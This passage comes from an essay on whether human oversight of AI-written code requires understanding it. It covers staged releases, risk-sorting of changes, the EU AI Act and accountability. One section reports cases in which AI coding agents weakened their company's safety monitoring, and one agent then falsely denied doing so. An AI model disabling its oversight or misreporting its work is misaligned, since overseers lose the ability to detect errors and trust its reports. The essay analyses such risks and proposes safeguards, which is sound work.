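The most important difference is that a developer who never looks at machine instructions still reads and changes the source code, which fully specifies what the program should do. If an agent writes the source code and nobody reads it, people have only the request and any existing tests. Ginac similarly objects to the comparison with calculators, because a mathematician using a calculator still works out the argument, while an AI coding model works out the argument too.

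The analogy to compiler output holds better when the specification is complete. If an agent rewrites a program to run faster and a proof checker confirms that the two versions are equivalent, people have about as little reason to read the new version as to read compiler output.

Managers are a closer parallel than compilers. The head of a hospital approves surgical work that she couldn't do, and people don't think her approval is meaningless. She relies on surgeons who understand the operation, have a track record, can answer questions and have their own reputations at stake. Most oversight in large organisations works like this, so oversight can't require the person who signs off to understand every detail.

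But in these cases somebody further down does understand. When an agent writes the code, an AI reviews it and a person approves it, perhaps nobody understands it. The manager can question the agent at any time and at any length, but it may not give a true account of what it did. The argument from management therefore refutes the demand that every approver understand the code, but not the weaker demand that someone understand it.

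### Limiting the damage

A more practical argument is that a team can control what happens after release. In a staged release, the team first gives a new version to a small share of users, monitors the results, and rolls back to the old version if something goes wrong.

Releasing a new version gradually can limit the harm from a bug without anyone having to understand the code. Suppose people use a service 100,000 times a day, and a new bug makes one use in 1,000 fail. If everyone gets the new version at once, there will be about 100 failures a day. If 1% of the traffic gets it on the first day, the team can expect one failure and has a 63% chance of seeing at least one. If the team sees none and moves to 10% on the second day, it can expect ten failures and is almost certain to see some. Users would suffer about 11 failures before the team rolled back the new version.

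Monitoring, staged releases and rollback work only for failures that someone notices soon and can undo. The late-fee function didn't crash when it paid a dollar to a reader who returned a book early, so error monitoring would have recorded a normal transaction. The library would have found the problem only if somebody was checking the fees, and rolling back the code would not have recovered the money. The overflow bug in Java's standard library would have passed any staged release, because it took about nine years to do visible harm.

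The Claude Code team's target has the same weakness. Incidents and reverts include only the problems that people noticed, and a team that understands its code less well may notice fewer. Checking whether a team meets the target also takes a lot of data. If 2% of changes cause an incident, a team would need about 14,000 changes before cutting human review and another 14,000 afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2.5%. A busy team with many agents can make that many changes. But no team can use this method to learn how much human review it needs to prevent a disaster that it expects once in ten years.

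Fung suggests three other numbers for managers to track: how soon new staff become productive, how long pull requests take, and how many changes involve Claude. She warns against confusing throughput with success. All three numbers could improve even as engineers understood less of the code. Fung counts it as progress that engineers on her team now ship real code in their first week, but Ginac would want to know whether they could explain that code.

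Real incidents rarely settle whether oversight requires understanding the code. Ginac examines several outages at Amazon in late 2025 and early 2026, after the company had made an AI coding agent its recommended tool. Amazon says that only one of the March incidents involved AI tooling and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal page. Amazon corrected the page, and it had already begun requiring peer review for access to live systems after an earlier outage. Ginac points out that these measures limit risk without building anyone's understanding, but concedes that the public record doesn't show what the engineer understood.

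Ginac sorts other safeguards in the same way. Property-based testing and audits of a program's dependencies (the outside packages it uses) limit what a badly understood change can do. To build understanding, maintainers could work out an important change themselves before or after an AI writes it, though this takes time. Before a consequential change goes live, the person responsible could also say what it would do in a particular kind of failure, such as the payment service receiving the same request twice. This may both build understanding and limit the effects of a badly understood change. Ginac has not tested any of these proposals.

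### Deciding which changes are low-risk

A team that can recognise low-risk changes can sensibly ship them unread, because experts who don't spend time on typing errors in help pages have more attention for other changes. Yang and colleagues recommend scaling both human and AI review to the complexity of a change, since AI reviewers miss more bugs in changes that are large or mix different kinds of file.

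However, a change's complexity is a poor guide to its consequences. Deleting one line can switch off a security check. The sorting also has to be very accurate when there are many changes. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes a week, of which ten are dangerous, and its sorting rule labels 5% of the dangerous ones as low-risk. A dangerous change would then ship unread about every two weeks. In LeadDev's survey, most respondents said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer attention, so a 5% error rate may be optimistic.

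### Changes that weaken a safeguard

All these methods depend on monitoring that works. In October 2026 OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguard, but treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it. One then falsely told the user that it had not. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pursues its task too stubbornly, but that it had no satisfying explanation yet. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that the company did not consider the incidents among its most severe.

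A change that disables monitoring differs from an ordinary mistake, whatever the reason for it. Suppose monitoring catches nine out of ten bad changes within a day. The team will probably find a mistake elsewhere in the program and can undo it. Once the monitoring is disabled, later mistakes no longer show up either. The number of recorded incidents falls, and a team that uses that number to decide how much human review it needs would conclude that it can review even less.

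The two cases also show why a team should sort changes by what they touch. Both agents were working on ordinary coding tasks, so someone who judged the risk by the assignment would have seen no reason to look closely. In one case, asking the agent would not have been enough either, because it gave a false answer.

The best argument for requiring people to understand at least some code comes from Bodkin and colleagues, who observe that the systems that control AI agents are themselves software, and that people have to understand that software to rely on it. It makes up a small part of most companies' code, so people could read it even if they couldn't read the rest. Fung's rule that specialists review security-sensitive code would cover much of it, if the rule applies to every change that affects such code.

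Other safeguards can supplement human understanding of the code, and sometimes they work better. A company can deny agents permission to alter the monitoring, or run a second system that raises an alarm when the first stops reporting. OpenAI says it is working to make monitoring harder for its models to disable. Comprehension audits would be a poor way to catch a single change to the monitoring, because they examine a small sample and aim to detect a general loss of understanding.

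### What the EU AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' capabilities and limitations. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the article doesn't clearly specify how much understanding this requires.

The requirement also concerns the AI system, not the code it writes. An overseer who knows that a coding agent often mishandles dates understands one of its limitations, but may not know how the agent's late-fee function handles an item returned early. Designing a system so that an overseer can understand it also doesn't ensure that the overseer will.

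Some older rules do test people's knowledge, such as those Bodkin and colleagues mention for nuclear reactor operators, drug makers and companies' financial statements. These rules apply to fields whose principles experts understand well, which is less true of AI. US bank regulators expect careful management of the risks from statistical models, but their revised 2026 guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing.

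### Does accountability make people check more?

Many companies hope that making someone responsible will lead to careful review. The Claude Code team's account has a section titled "You land it, you own it", where "land" means "merge".

Some evidence suggests that responsibility changes behaviour. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who saw themselves as accountable for their decisions made more effort to verify information and showed less automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests. The experiment is three decades old and did not involve AI-written code, so it supports the general idea more than any particular policy.

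More effort helps only a person who knows what to look for. Ginac proposes asking a maintainer who missed a fault to check again. If the maintainer now finds it, the problem was attention, and accountability might have helped. If not, the maintainer lacks the necessary understanding of the system. The engineer with the payment service felt responsible and checked promptly, but her understanding of the code was out of date.

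Accountability can also fall on the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where someone takes the blame for a system they could neither understand nor control. A developer who must approve more code than anyone could read in a working day is close to that position. Making her the owner of every change lets the company blame her for failures, but she still has no more time to review the code.

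Bodkin and colleagues try to prevent this by making their audits blameless. A failed audit stops the release but must not lead to discipline or a worse performance review, and the team is held responsible as a group. They also expect staff to take more care if they know they may be audited, citing an experiment by Mosier and colleagues. These two aims may conflict, because people in that experiment took more care when they felt accountable for their own decisions, whereas in a blameless audit the organisation bears the consequences. The proposed pilot would ask participants whether the audits changed how they work. Comparing teams that expect an audit with similar teams that don't would be a better test, since it wouldn't rely on people to report how careful they were.
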